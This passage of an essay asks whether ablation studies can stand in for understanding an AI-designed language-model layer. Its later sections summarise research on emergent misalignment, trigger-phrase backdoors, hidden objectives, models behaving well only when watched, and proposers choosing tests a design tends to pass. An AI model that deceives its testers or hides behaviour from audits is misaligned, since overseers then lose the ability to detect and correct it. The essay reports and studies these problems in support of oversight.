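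| Finding a planted fact | 25.79% | 29.76% | +3.97 points | 66.86% | 67.29% | +0.43 points |
| Retrieval from real documents | – | – | – | 32.52% | 33.41% | +0.89 points |

CFDN is ahead in every row at the larger size. This is the best evidence for the design, because the search had not selected CFDN for its results at this size. But the gains in perplexity and in finding planted facts all shrank with size, and the gain in finding planted facts almost disappeared.

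The common-sense result moved in the opposite direction, from a small loss to a gain of 1.88 points. CFDN beat GDN2 on all eight tests in that average. But BoolQ alone contributes 0.81 of the 1.88 points, and in the earlier tests of Transformer modifications, BoolQ accuracy moved by 3 points when only the make of chip changed. GDN2 was also the weakest of the four designs that Liu and colleagues trained at this size, and CFDN led the strongest of the others by 0.63 points. They trained each design once per size, all with the same seed, so the noise floor is unknown here too.

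The 0.43-point gain in finding planted facts is an average over 14 tests, which vary the type of fact and the length of the text. CFDN did better on six, worse on six and equally well on two, with differences ranging from 15 points worse to 32 points better. In one test, CFDN led by 24 points at the small size but trailed by 15 at the large one.

### A search score that misled

During the search, the agents received scores from a shortened set of tests. In these tests, CFDN led GDN2 by three correct answers out of 2,048 on the common-sense questions. Its biggest lead was in finding planted facts, where it scored 50.00% and GDN2 scored 28.91%.

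The shortened test was easier than the real task. The evaluation program gave the model the first token of the answer and, at every later step, the correct answer so far, so the model only had to continue from there. CFDN's lead fell from 21 points in this test to 4 in the full evaluation, where the model had to write the whole answer itself.

One type of planted fact accounts for most of the difference. In texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN's score on this type fell from 98.44% during the search to 1.00% in the full evaluation, while GDN2's fell from 25.00% to 19.20%. CFDN could probably finish the answer when given its beginning, but could not produce the beginning itself. This type accounted for about 60% of CFDN's gain in finding planted facts during the search. In the full evaluation, CFDN scored lower on it than GDN2 at three of four text lengths.

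So the agents chose CFDN partly for an improvement that was not real. CFDN still led on the other types of fact at the small size, and its perplexity gains did not depend on this test. A human team can make the same mistake, but an automated search tries so many designs that it is more likely to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the test.

The choice of search target also matters. Liu and colleagues ran a separate search that scored designs only on language modelling. Its winner had a LAMBADA perplexity of 46.40, much better than CFDN's 52.33, but did worse than CFDN on WikiText, the common-sense questions and finding planted facts. They ran only one search for each target, so chance may explain part of the difference.

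### Ablations of the team

Liu and colleagues report several controlled ablations in their paper on CFDN, but they removed parts of the research team of AI agents rather than parts of CFDN. In one search the agents had no notes on different fields. In another they lost their private notes between proposals. In a third every agent got the same number of turns, whereas in the full team agents that had done well got more.

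The combined score below averages the improvements over GDN2 on three measures, each divided by a fixed scale. The last column counts the designs that scored higher than the earlier design they were based on.

| Search | Best combined score | Designs better than their predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 9 of 41 (22%) |
| No notes on different fields | 0.54 | 12 of 42 (29%) |
| No private memory | 0.56 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
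| Equal turns | 0.76 | 15 of 46 (33%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that removing any one of these features markedly weakens the discoveries. The scores are consistent with that, but each row is a single search, and one exceptional design can decide a search's best score. The full team proposed CFDN in round 68 of 80. The team with equal turns ranked first in how often a new design improved on its predecessor, and the full team ranked third.

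Measuring how much the best score varies by chance would require repeating whole searches, each with more than 60 training runs. Without those repeats, the experiments give some evidence that the full team's organisation helps, but they show little about how much each feature adds.

The reported results do not show which parts of CFDN matter. Besides the vector memory, CFDN has a learned reference point from which the matrix memory measures what the model is looking up, a rule that rescales corrections to allow for that reference point, and a particular order for updating the two memories. Liu and colleagues do not report removing any one of these from the finished design, and the comparison with GDN2 removes all of them at once. A leave-one-out study would have to account for the fact that removing the reference point also removes the effect of the rescaling, which does nothing when the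 reference point is zero.

### Swapping the order of two updates

The closest thing to an ablation of CFDN happened during the search. One version, which updated the matrix first and the vector second, had better perplexity than its predecessor but did worse on common-sense questions and on finding facts. Another agent looked at this trade-off and swapped the order, which produced CFDN.

The swap is a substitution ablation, since both versions have the same two memories and only the order changes. It can show whether the order matters, but not whether the model needs the vector.

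The equations help to show what the order does. At each token, the two memories together make a prediction with some error δ. In CFDN, the vector learns from the whole of δ, and the matrix then learns from

remaining error = (1 − *c*²*β*/*κ*) δ

Here *c*² is the weight given to the vector, *β* is the average setting of the gates that control how much old content the model erases, and *κ* is the rescaling factor. At the start of training, *c*² is 1/128 and *κ* is 1, so if the gates are half open (*β* = 0.5), the matrix learns from 99.6% of the error.

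If the matrix goes first and all the other formulas stay the same, the matrix learns from the whole error and corrects about half of it, leaving the rest for the vector.

| Order | Share of the error the vector learns from | Share of the error the matrix learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Vector first (CFDN) | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matrix first | about 50% | 100% |

At this stage, the swap roughly doubles what the vector learns from each token and barely affects the matrix. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to the vector taking priority, which encourages the matrix to store only what the vector has not already captured. But their limits on these quantities mean the matrix always learns from at least 84% of the error at each token, so the vector never takes much away from it in a single step. Their explanation may still be right, because the vector does not fade and small corrections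 can build up over a long text.

To help decide between the two explanations, the developers could put the matrix first again and double the size of the vector's corrections. If the scores matched CFDN's, the useful change would be the vector's faster learning, and the order would be only one way to get it.

### Twenty changes in one bundle

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that improve the model's predictions on held-out text. In one search the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept made a larger model train 11% faster.

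The test on a larger model is good evidence that the 20 changes help when combined, but much weaker evidence that any single one does. If none of the 700 changes had worked, about 16 would still have beaten the baseline by two standard deviations by chance. Some of the 20 may therefore do nothing, and a developer who copied only one could easily pick one of those.

### How well models plan ablations

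Agents can already do most of the work in these experiments, but they are less reliable at deciding which experiments to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but choosing informative ablations takes the same kind of judgement as answering open-ended research questions.

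In AblationBench, Abramovich and Chechik tested how well AI models choose ablations. In one task, a model reads a paper through its method section and proposes five ablations, which the researchers compare with those in the paper. In the other, the model reads a whole submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the researchers compare with those the reviewers requested. The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average across the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched a target.

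Ten doctoral students also tried the first task, each with one paper. They scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 on a measure that combines the share of targets found with the share of proposals that match. The students did better largely because they made fewer irrelevant proposals. GPT-5.4 is older than the model behind CFDN, so current systems may do better.

The models were better at suggesting that a component be removed than at suggesting a replacement. When they proposed a modification, it was often a different hyperparameter value rather than a real alternative to the component. This is a serious gap for a design like CFDN, where one of the most informative experiments swapped the order of two steps without removing anything.

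Matching the authors' list is an imperfect measure of a good plan, because authors may leave out ablations that went badly. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the authors' ablations and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable. The model's low score is therefore not mainly due to good ideas that the authors had missed.

*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set an easier task, telling each model which component to study and asking only for the design of the experiment. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, for consistency with the source paper's set-up, and for clarity and logic. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for designs by human experts. Its lowest rating was for consistency. Common mistakes in the weaker designs included contradicting the source paper's baseline and removing only part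 of the component.

Another language model, acting as a judge, missed this difference, giving the designs by DeepSeek-R1-0528 an average of 4.68 and those by human experts 4.66. Across 14 possible judges, the best correlation with the experts' overall ratings of individual designs was 0.31. A developer who has one model check another's ablation plans can't assume it will catch the bad ones.

Brief expert feedback substantially raised the ratings of GPT-4o's designs. For a sample of its failed designs, experts wrote up to 50 words of feedback each, and the model tried again. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 4.6 for clarity and logic, and from 2.1 to 4.2 for consistency.

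## Can a set of ablations replace understanding of an AI-proposed design?

Suppose an AI agent proposes a new layer that no engineer can explain. The layer comes with an ablation bundle, a set of ablations that serves as evidence for the design's parts. The bundle includes every experiment an expert would ask for. The developer has to decide whether this evidence is enough to justify using the layer.

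Developers already rely on ablations in place of understanding for some designs by people. Many language models use SwiGLU, a gated layer, although Shazeer offered no explanation for its success when he proposed it and nobody has since settled why it works.

### What a strong bundle would contain

At a minimum, a developer should ask for:

- claims that name the model sizes, data, text lengths and metrics they cover
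- a dated prediction for each ablation, with the result that would count against it
- every run, including crashes and unfavourable results
- tests of the components in combination as well as one at a time
- several seeds and several model sizes
- some tests chosen by someone other than the proposer

Results for CFDN, a language-model design found by sixteen AI agents, show why claims need a stated scope. At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN beat GDN2, the design it started from, by an average of 0.43 points on tests of finding planted facts. It led by an average of 2.0 points on the twelve tests with texts of about 4,000 tokens or fewer, but trailed by an average of 8.9 points on the two with about 8,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained their models on texts of 4,096 tokens, so a claim limited to the lengths used in training would be stronger and more accurate than one based on the overall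 average.

Similarly, almost all of CFDN's average lead in retrieval from real documents comes from one of the six datasets. The lead was 0.89 points, and a set of filings to the US Food and Drug Administration contributed 0.85 of those points.

A prediction could address the loss on long texts. CFDN's vector memory does not fade as the model reads, so it may fill up with outdated information. If that causes the loss, removing the vector should recover most of the 8.9 points, and removing CFDN's learned reference point should not. If the proposer writes this down before the run, the results can show whether the explanation is wrong.

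The rule about crashes matters because a crash can be the most important result. HybridNorm improved accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters but broke down with all three seeds at 3 billion, so a bundle without the failed runs would contain only the success. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write their rules for excluding runs in advance, never exclude a run for a bad score, and report how many they excluded.

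A set of ablations should also be able to show that a part is unnecessary. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a margin beforehand and checking whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. A difference that is not statistically significant isn't enough, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. With a margin of half a point, an interval from −0.1 to +0.3 supports removing the part, but one from −0.4 to +0.9 does not, even though both include zero.

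### Seventy-two runs for CFDN

CFDN adds three things to GDN2: the vector memory, the learned reference point (with the rescaling that depends on it), and the rule that the vector updates before the matrix. Setting the vector's weight and the reference point to zero turns the equations back into GDN2's, so an experimenter can switch the additions off cleanly. Model size is also unlikely to confound the comparison, since CFDN needs only 0.013% more computation per token.

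Three components that can each be on or off make eight combinations, so testing them all with three seeds and three model sizes takes 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 runs. But the order of the updates makes no difference without the vector, so two of the eight combinations duplicate others, and only 54 runs are distinct.

The other 18 runs could test a third order, in which both memories update at once from the same error. That again makes eight distinct designs.

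| Vector memory | Order of updates | Without reference point | With reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | GDN2 | GDN2 plus reference point |
| Yes | Matrix first | third design | fourth design |
| Yes | Both at once | fifth design | sixth design |
| Yes | Vector first | CFDN minus reference point | CFDN |

Testing the extra order would make it easier to tell whether CFDN's vector helps because it takes priority over the matrix or because it learns from a larger error. When both memories update at once, the vector still learns from the whole error but no longer has priority. If this version scores as well as CFDN, priority is probably not why the vector helps.

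Three seeds per design are few, but the eight designs can share one estimate of the noise. If the spread between seeds is similar for all of them, the 24 runs at each size would place the true standard deviation between about 0.74 and 1.5 times the estimate, compared with 0.5 to 6 times for three runs alone. With a noise floor of 0.2 points, like that of Zhao and colleagues' baseline, the bundle would have an 80% chance of detecting a leave-one-out effect of half a point. Using Krishnamachari's minimum of ten seeds would make smaller effects detectable but take 240 runs in total.

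Liu and colleagues used models of 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a third size might be about 450 million. By the 6*ND* formula, a run at the largest size takes roughly 50 times as much compute as one at the smallest. The 72 runs would take about as much compute as 28 of the largest runs, whereas the 63 models trained in the search that found CFDN took little more than one. Testing CFDN's parts would take more than 20 times the training compute used to find it, not counting the compute used to run the agents.

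A developer could save about a third by training only five designs at the largest size: CFDN, GDN2, and CFDN with each addition removed or reversed in turn. However, the developer would learn little about how the additions interact at that size.

### How a certificate differs

Some discoveries are much easier to check than to make. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by giving its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding them took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication. The factors are a certificate, a piece of evidence that is quick to check and settles the claim.

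The formula for how much of the prediction error δ CFDN leaves for the matrix has a certificate of this kind. The vector's share of the prediction is *cβ* times the vector, and the first update adds (*c*/*κ*)δ to the vector. The prediction therefore moves by

*cβ* × (*c*/*κ*) δ = (*c*²*β*/*κ*) δ

and the error left for the matrix is

δ − (*c*²*β*/*κ*) δ = (1 − *c*²*β*/*κ*) δ

This holds for every seed, model size and text, whoever derived it. But it is a fact about the equations, and a developer wants to know whether a model with these equations predicts text better than GDN2. No comparable proof settles that, because it depends on what a model learns from billions of words.

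Releasing the trained weights would let others check part of the claim with little computation. Liu and colleagues' WikiText test has about 322,000 tokens, and they trained the larger CFDN on 87 billion. Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as scoring, so repeating the test would take roughly one 800,000th of the computation needed to train the model again. A repeat would confirm that these weights get this score, but not that another seed would do as well or that removing the vector would lower the score. Those claims are about training, so confirming them requires training again.

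An outsider could retrain a random sample instead of the whole bundle. If a proposer misreported 12 of the 72 runs, retraining eight chosen at random would have a 79% chance of including at least one of the 12. The outsider would still have to allow for the noise floor. This check can catch false reports, but it can't establish whether the 72 runs were the right ones to do.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

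Medicine is the best precedent for relying on tests without knowing the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes how the philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to defend accurate medical AI that nobody can interpret. London argues that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows how. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" because it could lead to deaths.

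A convincing explanation can also lead to harm. For much of the 20th century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Randomised trials later showed, without a better theory of how breast cancer spreads, that patients lived as long after smaller operations.

Psychologists have carried out something very close to an ablation, called a component study or dismantling study. In the 1990s, Neil Jacobson and colleagues studied cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, which combines behavioural activation (helping patients return to rewarding activities) with teaching them to question negative thoughts and to work on deeper beliefs about themselves. One group of patients received the full therapy, a second received activation and work on thoughts, and a third received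 activation alone. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, report that the three groups, each of about 50 patients, did not differ significantly.

The result influenced practice. According to *Comparing the effectiveness of behavioral activation in group vs. self-help format*, behavioural activation is now a separate treatment with substantial evidence behind it. It is also simpler than the full therapy, and therapists need less training to provide it.

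The original study gave weak support for such a change. Watkins and Newbold cite an estimate that a trial would need 274 patients per group to detect the smallest difference that matters to patients. With 50 per group, the chance of detecting that difference is about 22%. All three groups received activation, so the study could not show what activation contributed. It also covered only three of the eight possible combinations.

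Better evidence came later. *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation*, a plan for further analysis of trials comparing the two therapies, describes a large trial in which behavioural activation was not inferior to cognitive therapy. Watkins and Newbold themselves designed a trial of online therapy that tests 32 of the 128 possible combinations of seven components in 767 adults.

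Even a perfect component study would not show how a treatment works. Watkins and Newbold point out that behavioural activation might work by changing how patients think, although it doesn't address their thoughts directly. A health service can still choose the simpler treatment without knowing whether this is true, which is good evidence that component tests can guide some decisions by themselves.

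Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate diagnosis does not guarantee a better outcome, because doctors may ignore or misread a system they don't understand. For an AI layer, this is mainly a reason to measure outcomes such as how well the finished product works, instead of validation loss. Users never have to interpret the layer, but the engineers who repair the model may need to understand it. Hugging Face's team found the fault in SmolLM3 partly because they knew what the software was supposed to do when it split a matrix between two chips.

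### Knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward gives the most direct argument that ablations are a form of understanding. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds that explaining an outcome means being able to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", which are about how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. Researchers answer one of these questions with each ablation by making the change and measuring the result. Someone with all 72 results for CFDN could say what happens to its score without the vector, without the reference point, or with the updates in another order.

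Woodward also requires that an intervention on a cause affect the outcome only through that cause. Many ablations don't meet this condition, for example when removing a layer also makes the model smaller, or when setting an output to zero gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. The CFDN bundle would come close to meeting it, because the extra parts add almost no computation and every model trains from scratch.

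An ablation table covers only the changes somebody has already tested. The bundle for CFDN would not show what happens with two vectors, or with a vector that fades. Woodward holds that an explanation should rest on a relationship that continues to hold across a range of changes, so that it also covers changes nobody has tried. The algebra of the remaining error provides such a relationship for the update rule. A table of scores provides one only if the scores follow a pattern that a researcher can extend and then test.

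By this standard, understanding comes in degrees, and a bundle of ablations provides some. A bundle with more varied interventions, such as testing several values of the vector's weight and not just on and off, would provide more.

### How the parts fit together

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver accepts much of Woodward's account of causes, but argues that explaining what a system does also requires knowing its parts, what each part does and how they are organised. One of his examples is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predicted its shape accurately. According to Craver, the equations did not explain how the cell membrane changes during an impulse, because nobody yet knew about the channels that let charged particles through.

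On this view, a bundle that predicts every score could still leave CFDN unexplained. Engineers know from the equations how its parts connect, which is more than neuroscientists knew about the membrane in 1952. But the engineers don't know what training puts into the parts. The vector might store the topic of the text, its writing style, or a correction for some flaw in the matrix.

Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism requires that changing the part changes what the whole system does, and that the part changes when the system is put to work. Ablations test only the first condition. To test the second, a researcher could feed CFDN texts that switch topic halfway and record whether the vector changes at the switch. If it doesn't, the vector probably isn't tracking the topic, even if removing it lowers the score a lot.

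The nerve impulse also supports the other side, because Hodgkin and Huxley's equations were extremely useful before anyone had identified the channels, as long as researchers applied them to conditions like those of the original measurements. Craver shows that prediction differs from explanation, but not that a developer always needs both. A developer most needs to understand the mechanism when conditions fall outside the tested range, because that understanding may then be the only guide to which results will carry over.

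An explanation has to be tested too, because replacing a tested bundle of design choices with an untested explanation would be a step backwards. Ioffe and Szegedy proposed an explanation of why batch normalization works that many researchers accepted, but someone who relied on it would have wrongly expected added noise to spoil training.

### An effect far from the code

The most serious weakness of a set of ablations is that it covers only what somebody thought to measure. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. It describes giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with code that contains security flaws, and does not mention the flaws.

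Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They classed about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

If a developer had ablated these 6,000 examples and scored the two models only on coding, the ablation could have measured the effect on the code precisely without revealing the other effects. More seeds and model sizes would not have helped, because every run would still have been scored only on coding.

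Ablations worked well once the researchers had the right metric. In one, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class. The misaligned answers almost disappeared. Without looking inside the model, the researchers learned that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect, and that something about giving it to a user who hadn't asked for it mattered.

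Better understanding might not have warned anyone either. Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, and when they asked other researchers beforehand to rate a list of possible results, those researchers rated the real ones as very surprising. The lesson for a bundle is to test widely, much as drug trials record side effects throughout the body as well as the symptom the drug is meant to treat.

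Wide testing can miss problems too. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found little wrong.

Later, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers identified a pattern of activity inside the models that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model give fewer. Measuring the pattern also gave a warning in some models trained on a small share of bad data, where it was already more active while the standard questions still revealed no misalignment.

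All of these experiments changed the training data. There is no similar evidence that an architectural change such as CFDN's alters a model's values, so the case gives strong reason for caution about bundles for data and rewards, but less reason for caution about bundles for layers.

### Looking inside the trained model

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generalises this kind of concern in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He points out that nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, so training could produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Observation would be unlikely to catch this, since a deceptive model could behave well whenever it was watched. He therefore wants methods that reveal the problem directly, as a precise medical scan would.

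If he is right about deception, an unwanted aim that both versions of a model hide during tests would cancel out when an ablation compares them, as SmolLM3's software fault did.

The argument is weaker as an objection specifically to designs by AI systems. Nobody can fully read the inner workings of a model with GDN2 or an ordinary Transformer either, so a developer who rejects CFDN for this reason and uses GDN2 gains little. Engineers could also have a complete theory of why CFDN's update rule trains well and still miss a harmful aim in a chatbot that uses it.

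An unfamiliar design could be harder to inspect, though. Researchers have developed many inspection methods on Transformers, where they can see which earlier words each word draws on. CFDN instead blends those earlier words into a fixed-size memory. A bundle for such a design could include a test of whether existing methods still work on it.

Some evidence suggests that access to more than a model's answers helps auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained an unwanted aim into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had neither and failed. As an ablation of access, this is confounded because the fourth team lacked both, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from looking inside the model and how much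 from reading the data.

### When the proposer picks the tests

A mathematician may offer any proof of a theorem, because a bad one fails the check. But a proposer who chooses which ablations to present can mislead even if every result is accurate. Suppose a useless design has a 50% chance of winning each of 20 independent tests. It has a 99.4% chance of winning at least five, so its proposer can nearly always present a set of five accurate and favourable results.

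Running every experiment on the developer's own machines, with automatic logs, would expose the 15 missing tests only if the proposer had run them. Rewarding an agent whenever its design is accepted may teach it to favour experiments its designs tend to pass, even if it doesn't plan to deceive anyone. CFDN's search had a related problem through no choice of the agents, because the researchers had set a retrieval test that was too easy.

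Someone other than the proposer therefore needs to supply tests, preferably ones the proposer can't see until the design is final. If a fault would show up in one of every ten tests on an outsider's list, 22 tests drawn at random have a 90% chance of finding it. If it would show up in one of every hundred, the outsider needs about 230 tests for the same chance. Drawing more tests doesn't help if none on the list can reveal the fault. For example, a list of coding problems would have no suitable test for emergent misalignment.

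Another AI system could choose the tests, but it may miss the same flaws as the proposer. Liu and colleagues hid the author's name from the reviewing agents, but authors and reviewers all ran on the same language model. A flaw the model tends to overlook could get past the author and both reviewers. An outside tester is therefore more useful if it is a different model or a person who knows the field.

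### Where a bundle is enough

How much a developer should rely on a set of ablations depends on how much the planned use differs from the test conditions, and on what happens if the conclusions drawn from the ablations are wrong.

| Use | Likely cost of a mistake | Is a strong bundle enough? |
|---|---|---|
| New layer in a model within the tested range | wasted compute, a slightly worse model | usually |
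| Removing a part to simplify a model | a slightly worse model | yes, if the result is inside a margin set beforehand |
| The same layer in a model 100 times larger | a failed training run | no, the developer needs checks at sizes in between |
| New training data or rewards for an assistant | harmful behaviour far from the target task | only for the behaviour it tests |
| Explaining why the layer works | later designs built on a false idea | no, this needs tests of the mechanism |
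| Control of a system that acts unsupervised | harm that may be impossible to undo | no |

In the first two cases, waiting for an explanation probably isn't worth the delay. If the layer performs poorly, the developer can go back to the old one, and the finished model still has to pass the usual safety tests before release. Jacobson's study is a useful precedent, provided the bundle has the statistical power his study lacked.

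For a much larger model, the developer can treat the set of ablations as a reason to start, then train models of increasing size and compare each result with a prediction made beforehand. An explanation of why the design works would help the developer decide where to look for problems. For example, someone who suspected that HybridNorm would be unstable in deep networks could have tested a deep but narrow model first, using much less compute.

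People debating medical AI also treat systems that act alone differently. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who can check a diagnosis provides a safeguard that an autonomous system lacks.

That safeguard is weakest when an AI agent designs the training of its own successor and also supplies the ablations. A fault in the agent could then affect both the design and the choice of tests, and the successor might go on to design the next model. People would need to choose many of the tests themselves and keep the ability to stop and return to an earlier model. They would also need evidence from inside the successor, because they would expect good scores even from a model that had learned to behave well only during tests.
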